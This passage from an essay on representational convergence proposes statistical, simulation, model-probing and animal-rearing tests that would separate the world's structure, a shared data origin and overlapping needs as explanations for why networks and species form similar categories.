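3. Shuffle the model names on the table of leftovers, moving rows and columns together, and fit the regression again.
4. Repeat the third step several thousand times and compare the real result with the shuffled ones.

The division in the second step matters because, as Dekker and Krause explain, tests that use the raw coefficient are unreliable when the predictors are correlated.

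The terms uᵢ and uⱼ are another way to account for pairs that share a model. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) compared pairs drawn from 81 languages and gave each language such a term.

Neither approach solves Galton's problem. If ten of the thirty models are adjusted versions of one original, shuffling them individually treats them as ten separate cases. Researchers would have to shuffle whole families, which leaves far fewer possible shuffles. They should also check that the regression works on families left out of the data used to fit it. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) used model size and labels such as family and type of training to predict how well models could be aligned. The predictions scored 0.94 when the test cases were a random sample, but only 0.60 when they came from a family or base network that was left out of the fitting data.

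Even a perfect regression wouldn't settle what β₁ and β₄ mean. β₁ would be ambiguous because the shared data might describe the world accurately, and β₄ because a more capable model may just have learned that data more thoroughly. The practical obstacle is again that outsiders can't calculate D for most large models.

### Two worlds and two provenances

An experiment can separate these influences by changing them one at a time. Li and colleagues varied data overlap and task in this way, but all their data came from the same world. In a simulation, the experimenter can vary the world too.

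Suppose that a simulated world contains creatures with five features that vary independently: colour, shape, markings, posture and size. The experimenter controls three things:

- **World.** In world 1, creatures of the same colour live together. In world 2, creatures of the same shape do.
- **Provenance.** Networks learn from pictures that a recorder selects. Recorder 1 prefers pictures of creatures with matching markings, and recorder 2 prefers matching postures.
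- **Needs.** Every network has to learn which creatures are edible, which depends only on size.

The experimenter first switches from world 1 to world 2 while keeping the recorder, network design and task the same, then switches the recorder while keeping the world the same. The table shows which feature networks should mainly use to group the creatures under each explanation in its pure form.

| Combination | World's structure | Shared origin | Overlapping needs and senses |
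|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, recorder 1 | colour | markings | size |
| World 1, recorder 2 | colour | posture | size |
| World 2, recorder 1 | shape | markings | size |
| World 2, recorder 2 | shape | posture | size |

Real networks would probably use several of these features at once, so the experimenter would measure how much each influence contributes. Suppose two networks have a hypothetical agreement score of 0.9 if they share both world and recorder, 0.7 if they share only the world, 0.4 if they share only the recorder, and 0.3 if they share neither. Sharing a world then adds 0.5 if the recorder is also the same and 0.4 if it isn't, while sharing a recorder adds 0.2 if the world is also the same and 0.1 if it isn't, so the world would matter about three times as much as the recorder.

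The remaining 0.3 could come from the shared task, the shared network design or the similarity measure. Changing which feature makes a creature edible would isolate the effect of the task, and switching between a convolutional network and a transformer would isolate the effect of design. Design is part of a network's provenance, but it needs to be tested separately from the recorder.

Each combination also needs several networks with different random starting points. If the differences were only noise, as Bosch and colleagues think universality implies, they would vary from one network to the next. If every network from world 1 differs from every network from world 2 in the same way, the difference is systematic.

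The choice of training objective could decide the result in advance. A network trained only to judge edibility would benefit little from encoding where creatures live, and one trained only to predict which creatures appear together would benefit little from encoding size. The experimenter would therefore have to repeat the experiment with several objectives. The strongest support for the world-driven explanation would be networks grouping creatures by colour in world 1 even when their objective didn't reward it.

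The experimenter also decides how strong the recorder's preference is. A strong enough preference will always outweigh the creatures' real habits, so a result at a single strength would show little. The experimenter would learn more by strengthening the preference gradually, finding the point at which it outweighs those habits, and comparing that point with the selection biases in real photograph collections.

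The experiment would need only small networks, so it should be inexpensive. But a simulated world contains only the regularities its designers put there. The experiment could therefore show how convergence works, but not whether the difference between a dog and a fox is a real division in the world.

### What existing models agree about

Researchers can't retrain the largest existing models in a different world, but they can examine what those models have in common. Shared mistakes and category boundaries that are peculiar to people suggest that the convergence has a human source. The world itself is a more likely source when the models share structure that measurements confirm but people have never described.

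People group the seven stars of the Big Dipper because of how they look from Earth, but only five of them move through space together. A model that groups all seven reflects human tradition, while one that singles out the five reflects a physical relationship. However, a language model could have learned about the five from an astronomy book, so a proper test would need a relationship that nobody had written about.

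*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers from four language models by different companies and found that their biases about writing systems followed nearly the same pattern, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between pairs of models. The paper concludes that the bias doesn't come from one model's training, which seems right. But the four companies can draw on the same human record, which is a more likely source of a shared bias than the world is.

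Two systems with similar senses may be fooled by the same visual illusion without any common source. A shared mistake is therefore better evidence of a common source when it depends on a convention than when it depends on appearance. Researchers would also need to compare the human mistake with equally tempting mistakes that people don't make.

Another test uses word frequency. Bangachev and colleagues found that text models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones, even when they compared only words of the same type or length in tokens. The pattern fitted a rule in which noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer has 10 times the noise. We would expect this if the models were estimating the same thing from samples of different sizes, but that thing could be either the world or human writing about it.

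Things that are common in nature but rarely written about would help to separate the two explanations. If models trained on both text and scientific measurements agreed about soil bacteria only as much as we would expect from how little is written about them, the human record would be limiting their agreement. If they agreed much more, the measurements would probably be responsible.

Researchers looking for structure that people have not described first have to find out what the models' representations share. Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each representation as a short list of active features, in this case 32 to 128 from a dictionary of 16,384. These lists usually matched across models better than the original representations did, especially between images and text.

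Researchers could set aside the shared features that match a known human category and test the others against new measurements. For example, if a model of galaxy images and a model of spectra both picked out the same unnamed group of galaxies, astronomers could predict that the group's radio signal would also differ, and then measure it. They should make the prediction first, because any group of galaxies will differ from the rest in some respect.

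A successful prediction would be strong evidence that the group is real. The evidence would be nearly as strong if only one model had found the group, because it comes from the measurement rather than from agreement between models. The test can therefore support a particular category without showing that models generally converge because of how the world is structured.

The main obstacle is proving that nobody had described the structure before, which is difficult when the training set is the size of the web and impossible when a company keeps it secret. Sparse autoencoders also don't yield a unique list of features, so a shared feature may partly reflect how the researchers extracted it.

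### Counterparts in animals

Biologists can choose which lineages to compare, control what young animals experience, and alter genes. The three explanations predict different results for these tests.

| Test | World's structure | Shared origin | Overlapping needs and senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare related species whose habitats have different regularities | categories differ with the habitat | categories stay alike | categories differ only where needs or senses do |
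| Raise animals in surroundings with an altered regularity | categories follow the new regularity | categories stay the same | categories change only if the regularity affects what the animals must do |
| Alter a gene that two distant lineages share | the category survives or returns by another route | the category disappears in both | the category survives if the animals can still sense and use the distinction |

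The first test works best with many pairs of sister species from distant parts of the family tree. In each pair, one species should live where a regularity holds, such as red fruit being ripe, and the other where it doesn't. Each pair is a separate comparison, so if habitat made no difference, six pairs would all differ in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Pairs of octopuses, birds and fish would be more informative than six pairs of finches, because they are less likely to share an inherited tendency to respond to the habitat in a particular way.

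Suitable pairs may be hard to find, since species that move to a new habitat usually change their diet and senses as well. Also, few laboratories can compare similarity structures in more than one or two species.

Controlled rearing is the closest equivalent of the simulated worlds. Researchers could raise some chicks and young fish where colour indicates food, and others where shape does. The main cause would be individual learning if the animals' categories depended on their surroundings in both lineages, or inheritance if the categories depended on lineage.

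Rearing experiments can't show whether natural selection shaped an inherited category in response to the same regularity. They also cover only a small part of an animal's life, and overly artificial surroundings may impair its vision in general. Depriving young animals of normal experience raises welfare concerns.

Altering a shared gene would test whether two lineages form the same category because of something they both inherited, but it is hard to find a gene that affects the category without destroying the sense it depends on. An animal that lacks Pax-6, for example, develops without eyes, so researchers can't learn how it would have sorted what it saw. A better test would be to silence particular cell types in adults, such as the inhibitory neurons that crows and monkeys both inherited, and record whether the remaining neurons still respond most strongly to particular numbers.

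If silencing the inherited cells removed the preference in both species, the cells would be necessary for it, but they might not be why the two species agree. A brain also needs blood vessels to recognise numbers, but they wouldn't explain the agreement. To test that, researchers would have to alter the cells without silencing them and check whether the preferred numbers changed in the same way in both animals. The genetic tools for this are much better developed in mice and flies than in crows or octopuses.
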